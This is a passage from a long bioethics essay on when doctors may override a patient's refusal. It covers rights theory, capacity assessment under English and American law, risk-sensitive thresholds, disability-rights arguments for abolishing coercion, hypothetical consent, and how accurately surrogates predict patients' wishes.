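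To describe cases in which something outweighs a right, Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which means acting against it, from violating it, which means doing so wrongly. If a starving man eats a pie left to cool on a windowsill, he infringes the owner's property right. He may be justified, but he should still apologize, and pay for the pie if he can.

Other philosophers, known as specificationists, write the exceptions into the right itself. They would say that the owner never had a right to keep her pie from a starving man. Such rights are absolute within their limits. For example, Portmore thinks it may never be permissible to intentionally kill an innocent person who threatens nobody, against his will, unless doing so produces a very large amount of good. Thomson and Feinberg objected that nobody could list all the exceptions to even a simple right, and that specificationists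 could not explain why the starving man should apologize.

The disagreement affects what hospitals owe people they coerce. Suppose a hospital confines a man with drug-resistant tuberculosis until he is no longer infectious. If his right to leave never covered such cases, the hospital owes him nothing. If the hospital infringed his right with good reason, it owes him an explanation and perhaps his lost wages. Thomson's account seems better here, because the man has lost months of his life for other people's safety.

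DeGrazia and Millum also hold that rights are weighty but not absolute, and that how much it takes to outweigh a right depends on the interest that right protects. They think governments may sometimes require people to disclose private information, but they know of no actual case in which torture would be justified. Forced treatment of the brain falls somewhere between required disclosure and torture, and the case for it would have to be very strong.

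### Why her own benefit is different

If a large enough good can override a right, a doctor may ask why the patient's expected gain of 34 points is not enough. Defenders of rights usually answer that danger to other people can override her refusal but her own benefit cannot.

A patient can have the benefit of a treatment whenever she likes by agreeing to it, but people whom a stranger might infect cannot protect themselves by waiving any right of their own. The bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt allowed that the state might force people to accept vaccination if they would otherwise spread a disease to others who had not agreed to the risk and could not avoid it. In such a case, both the person being vaccinated and the people at risk have claims. When a doctor treats a patient solely for her own good, only she has a claim, and she has not waived it.

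A right to refuse treatment would be of little use to a patient if it gave way whenever the expected benefit was large. Doctors mostly recommend treatments that they expect to do a lot of good, so she could refuse only treatments that they were unlikely to recommend.

Portmore offers a test that supports the distinction. On his reading of Kant, we treat someone as a mere means if we use her for some end without her consent when she could reasonably refuse. She can reasonably refuse if her own reasons against it are at least as strong as anyone else's reasons for it. For example, Juan can reasonably refuse to be given a severe headache to spare several other people a mild one, but not if they would otherwise die. If only the patient stands to gain from a brain treatment, nobody else has a personal reason to set against hers, so by this test she can also reasonably refuse it. But the test leaves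 out her own interest in getting better, which a paternalist thinks should count.

Benefit to other people does not easily override a refusal either, unless they are in severe danger. Researchers may not force a man into a risky drug trial even if no one has volunteered and the drug would help many patients.

Some people think a person's own good can sometimes justify treating them without consent. Philosophy Talk's *The Limits of Medical Consent* describes an adult with very little self-control or foresight, who keeps promising to come in for treatment and never does. It suggests that others may have a duty to help even a fully autonomous person, and that this duty might sometimes outweigh the person's autonomy. The example is persuasive partly because the man seems to want the treatment. It would be harder to justify forcing it on a man who had thought about it and meant his refusal.

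### The case against forced psychiatric treatment

Psychiatry is the main field in which doctors regularly override refusals. Defenders of this practice usually say that treatment serves the patient's best interests and restores her autonomy. Many laws also require that she be a danger to herself or others. Cherry (2010), in *Non-Consensual Treatment is (Nearly Always) Morally Impermissible*, rejects both justifications and would interpret the danger requirement very narrowly.

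Cherry objects that the usual argument treats autonomy as one value to weigh against others. On a rights view, doctors need the patient's permission, and promising her more autonomy later does not give it to them. He also points out that adults may do many dangerous things for pleasure, money or country. They climb cliffs, race cars, join the Marines and give away a kidney, and nobody forces them to stop for the sake of their health.

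He is equally cautious about using danger to other people as a justification. American health officials estimated at the time that influenza killed more than 36,000 people a year, but the government did not force anyone to have a flu vaccine. If the state tolerates that risk, it needs a good reason to act against a psychiatric patient who poses a much smaller one. A specific threat to a particular person would be such a reason, but a diagnosis would not.

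An obvious reply is that a vaccine refuser can make her own decisions and a psychotic patient may not be able to. When an Illinois court stated an early version of the consent rule in *Pratt v. Davis* (1906), it covered patients "in full possession" of their mental faculties. Chwang, in *The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), argues against this restriction. He thinks rights should protect freedom, which children, animals and people who cannot reason well can all have, rather than autonomy, which only rational beings can have. He believes people who accept forced treatment for those who cannot consent are reasoning like consequentialists. His view would protect even the woman entering mania, unless her later approval could count as consent, as he thinks it might.

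*Coercive Measures in Psychiatry*, a review of the ethical literature, found that most authors accepted coercion under certain conditions. The minority who wanted an absolute ban thought that coercion violates dignity and integrity, and some of them would leave the police to deal with any danger to others. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, another review, reports that some authors argued that necessary treatment may help a patient recover her autonomy if illness has seriously impaired her ability to decide.

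### The charge of abandonment

The most serious objection to Cherry's position is that it can amount to abandoning people. IJFAB's *Involuntary Treatment of the Mentally Ill* raises concerns about forced medication but also asks how we can leave mentally ill people in terrible conditions on the street, or leave mothers without help when they love their adult children but fear them. A doctor who respects a refusal and hears a month later that the patient has died may not feel that he respected her. Epright also argues that an untreated illness may destroy the ability that the doctor was trying to respect.

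Defenders of rights can answer that a patient's refusal rules out force but does not excuse anyone from caring for her. A doctor can come back the next day, or offer a different drug, a lower dose, or a bed in an unlocked facility. He can also try to persuade her with good reasons, which DeGrazia and Millum count as a permissible form of influence. A doctor who leaves after the first refusal abandons her, but respecting her refusal does not require him to leave.

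The threat of force may keep people from seeking help. Cherry cites a survey in which 36% of 104 patients with schizophrenia and related conditions said that fear of coerced treatment was a barrier to seeking care. The figure does not show how many of them stayed away altogether, but it suggests that forcing treatment on some patients leaves others without any.

A dispute in the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, concerns the same question. A draft treaty would allow involuntary psychiatric measures only as a last resort, to prevent a significant risk of serious harm. In January 2026 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly opposed it, warning that writing such measures into law could hinder efforts to reduce them. In June the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted a non-binding recommendation that emphasizes consent, community care and help with making decisions.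 Widlas-Klimsiak (2026), in *Can safeguards make psychiatric coercion harder to end?*, argues that coercion may look necessary only because nobody paid for voluntary crisis services. She wants professionals who call coercion unavoidable to show which alternatives the patient actually had. She accepts that binding safeguards remain essential, and that a recommendation cannot make a government fund anything.

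This is a good reply for patients who would accept some other kind of help, but it does much less for the woman entering mania if she refuses all help tonight. Her family knows that she may be dead within weeks. Cherry's critics would treat her now, and anyone who holds that her refusal is binding whatever her state of mind has to accept that she may die because of it. Many defenders of rights are unwilling to accept that. They agree that benefit cannot override a valid refusal, but they deny that hers is valid.

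## The view that only a capable person's refusal is binding

Most medical law takes a middle position between expected value and rights. An adult who can make a particular treatment decision may refuse, however much she stands to lose. If she cannot make it, someone else decides for her, and the expected benefit becomes a reason to treat her. On this view, a doctor must leave a capable patient at a score of 40 if she refuses the brain treatment. He may have good reason to treat an incapable patient, whose expected score with treatment is 74 before subtracting the harm of forcing her.

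An English court applied the rule in 1993 to a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, who had paranoid schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot. He wrongly believed that he had been a distinguished doctor. His surgeon thought he would probably die unless his leg was amputated below the knee, but the patient refused. The judge found that, despite his delusions, he understood what the surgeon had told him, believed it and could weigh it, so nobody could amputate without his consent.

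People who decide for an incapable patient in England and Wales must act in her best interests, which include her past and present wishes, feelings and values as well as her health. In many American states, decision-makers instead use substituted judgment, which means trying to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Neither standard always favors treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* points out that a treatment may not work on an uncooperative patient, and that someone with a chronic mental illness will probably need to trust her doctors in the future. An incapable patient's refusal can also be evidence of how the treatment affects her. A woman who cannot weigh the case for an injection may still remember that the last one made her ill.

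### Soft paternalism

Mill described a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg built a general theory on cases like this. He accepted soft paternalism, which lets the state stop a person from harming himself if his choice is not voluntary enough to count as his own, but rejected hard paternalism, which would also override voluntary choices.

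Pugh (2024) explains in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* that, on this theory, a person needs certain abilities to make an autonomous decision, such as the ability to understand the relevant facts. A patient who has these abilities can make an autonomous decision that is bad for her, and her doctor must respect it. If she lacks them, respect for her autonomy gives him no reason to put her refusal ahead of her interests.

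Like the defenders of rights, Pugh denies that a capable patient's refusal is binding simply because patients usually know what is good for them. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a man who smokes although he knows it is against his interests. Most people would still let him smoke.

For a utilitarian, a refusal gradually counts for less as the patient's judgment gets worse. Under the capacity rule, a refusal is binding if the patient is just above the threshold for capacity, but is only one consideration among others if the patient is just below it. Two patients on either side of the threshold may be almost equally confused, so it matters a great deal where assessors set it.

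### How a clinician assesses capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers most medical decisions. Assessors start by presuming that an adult has capacity, so they need a reason to doubt it. A refusal may prompt them to look more closely, but they must not find someone incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

They then identify the specific decision in question. For the woman entering mania, it might be whether to take an antipsychotic drug tonight. She may be unable to make that decision now but able to make it next week, and she may still be able to decide tonight whom the hospital should phone.

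The assessor should give her a fair chance of passing by explaining in simple language what the drug does, what side effects it may have and what is likely to happen without it. He might also find a quiet room or ask her sister to sit with them.

To have capacity under the Act, the woman must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in making the decision, and communicate what she has decided. The assessor can check her understanding by asking her to explain the choice in her own words. She does this easily, remembers what he told her, and says clearly that she does not want the drug.

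The ability to weigh information is harder to test. American clinicians usually divide it into appreciation (recognizing that the information applies to oneself) and reasoning about the options. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* illustrates appreciation with a drug trial. A volunteer can show that she understands random assignment by comparing it to flipping a coin, and that she appreciates it by saying that she might receive the placebo herself.

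The woman agrees that mania can ruin people's lives but says hers is safe because she is not ill. The assessor asks about her last episode. If she said the same thing then and cannot take in that she was mistaken, he has evidence that she cannot weigh the risk. If she instead says she remembers the episode well and would rather go through another than feel the way the drug made her feel, she may be weighing the decision as well as anyone could.

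The assessor must also find that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain causes the inability. He then decides whether it is more likely than not that she lacks capacity. The answer has to be yes or no, although understanding, memory and judgment all come in degrees.

Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, cite a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

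### Whether higher stakes call for more capacity

In a 1992 English Court of Appeal case about an injured woman's refusal of a blood transfusion, the judge Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that took a position on this idea. Twenty-two of them, including Feinberg's, supported it. Twelve held that a serious decision requires stronger evidence of the patient's capacity but not greater capacity, and seven endorsed neither view.

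Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, picture a scale of decision-making ability on which a patient in a coma scores 0 and a patient with perfect abilities scores 100. With a fixed threshold of 50, a patient who scores 55 may make any decision. With a variable threshold, she might need only 40 to choose between two similar antibiotics but 65 to refuse an operation that would save her life. Others would keep the threshold at 50 but require stronger evidence that she is above it before accepting her refusal.

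Kim and Berens defend the variable threshold by comparing its mistakes with those of a fixed threshold. Assessors cannot measure ability precisely, so they will sometimes misjudge patients near the middle of the scale. Low-risk decisions are much more common than high-risk ones, so assessors using a fixed threshold wrongly find more of the people who are capable to be incapable. A variable threshold lets more of the people who are incapable decide for themselves, but mostly when little is at stake. When the stakes are high, it protects more of the people who are incapable but also overrides more of those who are capable.

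Critics reply that this still lets expected value help decide whose refusal is binding. The patient who scores 55 can consent to the operation but cannot refuse it, although both choices require her to understand the same facts. The philosopher Mark Wicclair found this odd, and also complained that a rule against overriding competent patients means little if doctors can raise the standard of competence whenever they dislike the outcome. The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked who should define harm. If the patient thinks that life with brain damage would be worse than death and the doctor disagrees, he will set the threshold according to his values rather than hers. Saks later accepted a stricter standard for extremely consequential decisions, but still objected to letting the evaluator judge whether a decision is good.

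Defenders of the variable threshold answer that competence often depends on danger. A moderately skilled tightrope walker may be competent to cross with a safety net but not without one. Pugh rejects the comparison because part of being a competent tightrope walker is not falling off, whereas people can make autonomous decisions that harm them badly. He prefers to require better evidence of competence when a decision is risky.

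A calculation shows how that might work. Let q be the probability that the patient has capacity, L the expected loss from respecting her refusal if she lacks it, and W the wrong of overriding her if she has it. Treating her has the lower expected cost when

(1 − q) × L > q × W,

which is when q is less than L ÷ (L + W). Suppose that W is worth 50 points. If treatment would gain her only 5 points, the doctor should respect her refusal unless the chance that she has capacity is below about 9%. For the brain treatment, which would gain her 34, the figure is about 40%. If she would die without it, and death scores 0, the figure is about 60%.

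Expected value matters here only because the doctor is unsure whether the patient has capacity. If he knew that she did, q would be 1 and no loss would be large enough to justify treating her. If he were only 95% sure, the loss would still have to exceed 950 points, far more than one patient can lose on this scale. But a variable threshold would let him override a patient whose abilities he had measured perfectly. Only the demand for better evidence therefore fits the principle that a capable person's refusal is binding.

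Fogal and Schwan describe two cases that this approach cannot handle. Hansel and Gretel each have an infected toe, and moderate paranoia makes them doubt that amputation is necessary. Both refuse it. Their abilities are identical, but Hansel's other illnesses mean that another infection would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's would be treatable. Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should override Hansel and not Gretel. A fixed threshold for capacity can't give that result, and a variable one can only if doctors say that Hansel is unable to decide and Gretel is able, despite their equal abilities.

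Fogal and Schwan conclude that doctors who override Hansel are being paternalistic and should admit it. They would drop the yes-or-no test of capacity and openly weigh a patient's autonomy against what he stands to lose. Anyone who shares their judgment about the two cases must accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh a partly autonomous refusal. Anyone who wants to keep the capacity rule must either let Hansel die or amputate Gretel's toe.

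In practice, the stakes influence assessors. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study that interviewed psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The two assessors may simply have disagreed, but several psychiatrists in the study described moving the threshold for capacity as the risk changed.

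English law may not allow this. In *Risk and Capacity*, Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin argue that the Mental Capacity Act requires neither more ability nor stronger evidence when the risk is greater. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, decided that patients need to understand information only "in broad terms". In a 2008 child protection case, Lady Hale held that serious consequences do not change the civil standard of proof. In the calculation above, a fixed standard of 50% amounts to treating L and W as equal. Shipsides and colleagues accept that risk can still affect the assessment, because a dangerous decision may involve more information, and the assessor should spend more time on it and consult more experts.

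### When the illness may supply the values

Anorexia nervosa raises a different problem. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed young women with the illness and reported in 2003 that the women generally did well on a standard test of capacity. They understood that they could die, but some minded gaining weight more than dying.

Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, separates two things people mean by respecting autonomy. Sovereignty is a person's control over what is hers to control, and authenticity is the fit between her life and her deepest commitments. Suppose Hugo has decided to go on a low-carb diet and then asks a colleague to bring him a hoagie for lunch. Bringing him a salad instead would suit his diet, but the choice of lunch is his. Schwan thinks capacity matters because respecting a capable patient's decisions usually satisfies both concerns.

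A patient with anorexia may understand her situation and reason well about it, but start from a commitment to thinness that she would not have without the illness. Respecting her sovereignty means accepting her refusal of food, while respecting her authenticity may mean feeding her.

Some theorists would therefore add a requirement that the patient's values be her own. This is hard to test, because people also get values they did not choose from parents, religion and grief. A doctor may also be too quick to blame the illness for a value that alarms him. He could ask whether she held the value before she fell ill, but a woman who has had anorexia since she was twelve may have no earlier adult values.

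English judges have usually dealt with the problem by asking whether the patient can weigh the information. In 2012 a judge found that a woman's fear of gaining weight made her unable to weigh the advantages of eating against the disadvantages, and he authorized doctors to feed her by force. In 2014 another judge agreed with a hospital that it should not force more treatment on a woman with anorexia and severe liver disease. She too lacked capacity to decide about treating her anorexia, but earlier compulsory treatment had brought no lasting benefit. Once the judges had found the women incapable, they based their decisions largely on the likely benefits and harms of treatment.

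### Capable patients whom psychiatrists may treat anyway

Many countries do not apply the capacity rule to psychiatric treatment. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors in England and Wales may detain a person with a mental disorder for her own health or safety or to protect others. They may then medicate her for the disorder without her consent, even if she has capacity, though after three months a second doctor must approve this. The Broadmoor patient's capacity therefore entitled him to refuse the amputation of his leg but not an antipsychotic drug.

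The law already makes one significant exception. If a capable patient refuses electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure, doctors may not give it except in an emergency. Parliament evidently thought a capable patient's refusal could bind psychiatrists, at least for this treatment.

The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on December 18, 2025, tightens the criteria for detention. It also requires a compelling reason and a second doctor's approval before anyone medicates a detained patient who has capacity and refuses. According to Camden Council's *Mental Health Act 2025*, written for its staff, the changes will come in over several years, with the main ones not expected before 2027. In the meantime, doctors still work under the 1983 Act. Critical Psychiatry's *Will new Mental Health Act make much difference?* (2025) calls the reform a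 lost opportunity for a review truly based on rights. Even when the new Act is fully in force, psychiatrists will be able to override the refusals of some patients who have capacity.

American courts have distinguished more sharply between confining a person and medicating her. In 1975 patients at Boston State Hospital challenged forced medication in *Rogers v. Okin*. A federal judge ruled that, except in emergencies, committed patients could refuse antipsychotic drugs until a court found them incompetent. The appeals court agreed that mental illness does not by itself make a person incompetent but gave doctors more discretion. After the Supreme Court sent the case back in 1982, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a judge must decide whether a patient is competent. If she is not, the judge must also decide what she would choose if she were competent. A Massachusetts hospital may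 therefore confine a woman because she is dangerous and still have to accept her refusal of a drug if she is competent. Some other states leave the decision to hospital doctors.

Several American governments have recently made commitment easier. California widened its definition of grave disability in a 2023 law, which counties had to apply by January 2026. The definition now covers people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care, and people with severe addictions. New York made a similar change in 2025 for people whose mental illness prevents them from meeting basic needs. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to encourage the commitment of homeless people with mental illness. But outside an emergency, California and New York still hold a separate hearing on capacity before doctors can medicate a committed patient over her objection, so the new laws expand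 the state's power to confine people more than its power to medicate them.

A dangerousness test is easiest to defend when the patient threatens other people, since her capacity does not make them safer. But Cherry's point about people who refuse flu vaccines applies here too, because the state tolerates greater risks from people with no psychiatric diagnosis.

### The case for abolition

Disability groups regard that difference in treatment as discrimination. Under the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a disability can never justify depriving someone of liberty, and disabled people have legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, on an equal basis with others.

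The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities thinks the Convention rules out capacity tests as well as danger tests. In 2014 it told states not to take away a person's legal right to decide because she lacks mental ability. It said they should instead help her decide, for example through a trusted friend or information she can understand. If nobody can find out what she wants, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

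The argument has some force against capacity tests. People often make decisions they do not understand. Schwan mentions a groom too in love to see what is wrong with his relationship, and no official would assess his capacity to marry on that ground. Under the Mental Capacity Act, only someone with an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain can lack capacity, so a patient with a diagnosis faces a test that the groom does not.

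One reply is to apply the same test to everyone. In 2006 the lawyer John Dawson and the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed a single law for physical and mental illness, with incapacity as the only ground for involuntary treatment. Doctors would have to respect a capable refusal from a patient with schizophrenia as they would from a patient with cancer. Northern Ireland passed such a law in 2016 but has brought only parts of it into force. Abolitionists object that assessors would still find disabled people incapable more often than others. That is true, but it is not clearly unfair if these people really cannot make the decision, just as it is not unfair that paramedics treat more unconscious people than conscious ones without consent.

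Some governments reject the committee's interpretation. When Australia ratified the Convention, it declared that the Convention allows compulsory treatment as a last resort, with safeguards. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, has also accepted confinement as a last resort to protect people from serious harm.

The Council of Europe has not settled the question either. Its Parliamentary Assembly opposed the draft treaty on involuntary treatment in the opinion *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2026). The opinion asks for a study of whether the draft is compatible with the UN Convention, but also recognizes the need for a framework for exceptional, last-resort measures. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)8* (2026) keeps the distinction between people with and without capacity. It tells governments to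 respect the "will and preferences" of people without capacity, and allows exceptions only under strict legal safeguards. Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026), which thirteen organizations endorsed in July, argues that this recommendation strengthens the case for abandoning the treaty. The UN committee on disability had renewed its call for the draft treaty's withdrawal a few days earlier.

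It is unclear what respecting will and preferences requires for the woman entering mania. Tonight she wants to be left alone, but suppose that whenever she is well, she wants her doctors to step in early, before she loses her job or her life. If they follow her current preference, they will leave her untreated. If they follow the one she has held for most of her adult life, they will treat her over her objections and have to justify this by appealing to what she would agree to if she were well.

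## Treating people according to what they would have agreed to

An unconscious woman arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Like the man injured in the bus accident, she can neither consent nor refuse. The natural explanation of why a doctor may treat her is that she would have agreed if awake. Some people also appeal to hypothetical consent when a patient refuses. For example, the doctors of the woman entering mania may say that she would accept treatment tonight if she were well.

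The emergency exception applies only when nobody knows what the patient wants, so doctors first have to look for evidence of her wishes. The Technical University of Munich's summary of a radio interview, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), gives the usual order. A living will comes first. Without one, relatives or legal representatives try to work out what the patient would want. Doctors decide by her best interests only if an acute emergency leaves no time for that.

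A consequentialist can defend the exception without mentioning consent, because a transfusion has a far higher expected value than letting the woman die. To see whether hypothetical consent adds anything, suppose a second woman is a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids transfusions, and has as much to gain from surviving as the first. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, uses a Christian Scientist but notes that a Jehovah's Witness would do just as well. The Witness has not refused the transfusion, just as the first woman has not agreed to it. Enoch is sure that there is some moral difference between the two cases, though he is not sure that the doctor must let the Witness die. The obvious way to describe the difference is that the first woman would have consented and the Witness would not.

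### Two objections to consent that nobody gave

A patient consents by using her power to waive a claim. If she would have used that power but did not, she still has the claim. Ronald Dworkin made the same point about contracts when he said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If this is right, the doctor who gives the transfusion acts without consent and needs some other justification.

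The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work. The woman would have agreed for some reason, perhaps because she wants to see her children grow up, and that is already a reason to save her. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to her, it runs:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
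3. "Because" is transitive: if A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

The two objections are hardest to answer together. Defenders of hypothetical consent may say that it matters because it expresses the patient's will, but she has not expressed her will. They may instead say that it matters because she has good reasons to consent, but they could then appeal to those reasons directly and leave consent out.

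### Why her reasons may not matter

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent with solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance dissolve in water, and a biologist explaining what the substance does in a cell may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, the unconscious woman might have agreed because she fears death, loves life, always does what doctors tell her, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases but not when she would have refused, then what matters to him is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

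Appealing to what a patient would have agreed to works best when the imagined conditions change little about her. Imagining her awake leaves her values as they are, but imagining her rational may change them, because a doctor who asks what a rational person would agree to is already asking which option has the best reasons behind it. A doctor who says that any rational patient would accept the brain treatment is recommending the option with the higher expected value and treating that recommendation as the patient's consent.

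### Having the final say and living by one's commitments

A man who is terrified of needles would also have refused the transfusion, but Enoch thinks a doctor may give it to him once he is unconscious. The man probably wishes he were not afraid and would not want his fear to kill him. The Witness wants to refuse and also wants to be someone who refuses. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such desires about desires to explain what it is to identify with what one wants. Enoch concludes that a transfusion goes against something close to the core of the Witness's self, whereas the man's fear is much more superficial.

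Enoch traces this to two concerns within autonomy, which closely match the two that Schwan distinguishes. Non-alienation, like Schwan's authenticity, means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final say. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter refusing to pass it because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is his, and she could not justify refusing by arguing that he would have declined the salt if he had thought about his blood pressure.

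Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can serve only non-alienation. The Jehovah's Witness still has her commitments while she is unconscious, so a doctor can act in accordance with them. But a decision someone would have made does not give them the final say. For the same reason, Enoch thinks a man cannot excuse sex with a woman who said no by claiming that she would have agreed under other conditions.

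Enoch also says that sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious, but this claim needs a limit. The surgeon who tried out a harmless procedure on his hernia patient could not defend himself by showing that she would have agreed, because he could have asked her that morning. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. It seems that what a person would have said can justify an intervention only if nobody could have asked her and waiting would harm her too much. The emergency exception already has roughly these limits.

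The woman entering mania is awake and refusing treatment. Her doctors may be right that her refusal conflicts with everything she cares about when she is well. If so, forcing treatment on her would not alienate her from her deep commitments and might even protect them, but it would not follow that others may overrule her. Defenders of the capacity rule think others may do so because she lacks capacity, while defenders of an unconditional right to refuse think nothing gives others that right. Hypothetical consent can help her doctors choose a treatment if they already have the authority to decide for her, but it cannot give them that authority.

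Enoch warns that a state that tried to apply his account would have to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. This is a serious worry in psychiatry, where the person who judges which of a patient's desires are superficial is often the one whose treatment the patient is refusing.

### The chance that she would agree

A doctor rarely knows whether an unconscious stranger would have agreed to a treatment. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients in the stranger's position would agree and 30 would refuse. Treating all of them would go against the wishes of 30, while treating none would deny 70 a treatment they would have wanted.

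Treating everyone leads to 30 mistakes and treating no one leads to 70, so if the hospital only counts mistakes, it should treat everyone. By that method, it should treat whenever the chance of agreement is above 50%. But the method assumes that treating someone who would have refused is as bad as failing to treat someone who would have agreed. If an unwanted intervention is twice as bad, treating everyone does 60 units of harm and treating no one does 70, so treating everyone is still slightly better. If it is three times as bad, the totals are 90 and 70, and the hospital should treat no one. The two policies do equal harm when an unwanted intervention is about 2.3 times as bad.

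Defenders of rights have a reason to think that intruding is worse than failing to treat, because a doctor who treats an unwilling patient does something to her, whereas a doctor who holds back lets an illness take its course. But the two errors also differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone can correct them. A patient who wakes after an unwanted transfusion can refuse the next one, but nobody can help a patient who has died for lack of one, so in that case failing to treat seems at least as bad as intruding. Permanent changes to the brain are different, because a patient who would have refused one cannot undo it. And if she is likely to wake tomorrow, the doctor can usually wait and ask her.

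If Enoch is right, the 30 refusals are not all alike either. Suppose that 18 of these patients would refuse only because they fear needles. Treating everyone would then go against the deep commitments of 12 people, and treating no one would fail the other 88.

In some emergencies, patients are very likely to agree to treatment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* studied 200 patients, each paired with a relative or other person who might decide for them, and found that 195 of the patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment for a hypothetical stroke. If a doctor had to treat all 200 alike, withholding the drug would be the better policy only if giving it to someone who would refuse were more than 39 times as bad as withholding it from someone who would accept. People who hold that a right to refuse forbids some gambles, whatever the totals, will want a different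 kind of threshold.

### How well relatives predict

If there is time, doctors usually ask the family. A surrogate, the person who decides for a patient, often has to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others ought to decide the same way. Enoch's account supports the moral claim if the prediction follows the patient's commitments. Accurate answers to the factual question matter a great deal in intensive care. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

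Researchers test surrogates by giving a patient a hypothetical scenario, such as a stroke that leaves her in a coma and dependent on a ventilator, and asking whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. They separately ask the surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

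*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia research, found a median of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. The reviews disagree somewhat about whether talking beforehand helps. One small study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to much better predictions, but Shalowitz and colleagues found no overall benefit. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations seemed mainly to make surrogates less likely to answer that they did not know.

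Whether a rate of 68% is better than chance depends on how many patients give the same answer. In the stroke study, relatives were right about the clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time, but guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Because almost all the patients said yes, the relatives' agreement with them was only slightly better than chance. When relatives predicted whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial, their agreement was no better than chance.

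Following relatives' judgments can still be worthwhile, as the earlier example shows. If relatives are right about 68% of the 70 patients who would agree and 68% of the 30 who would refuse, the hospital would fail about 22 patients and intrude on about 10, making 32 mistakes in total. Treating everyone would cause only 30 mistakes, which is better if all mistakes count equally, but all 30 would be intrusions. If an intrusion is even a tenth more serious than a failure, asking the relatives is slightly better. If it is twice as serious, asking them does about 42 units of harm, compared with 60 for treating everyone.

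Not all surrogates try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly educated white American women, said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some apparent failures of substituted judgment may therefore be decisions to do what seems best for the patient.

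The task is even harder for patients who have never been able to decide, such as newborns. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that substituted judgment makes no sense for them. Andersson and Johansson, in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, reply that if an unconscious patient can have interests, there can also be facts about what a patient who has never been conscious would choose. Even if there are such facts, a newborn has no commitments that treatment could go against, so Enoch's reason for caring about hypothetical consent does not apply. Parents and doctors then have little to base a decision on except what would be good for the child.

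### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as well as a relative could. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and do not want it otherwise, so the rule predicted this preference for every patient. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule matched patients' choices 78.5% of the time and surrogates matched them 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios involved familiar things like comas and resuscitation.

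The rule ignored everything about the individual patient. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

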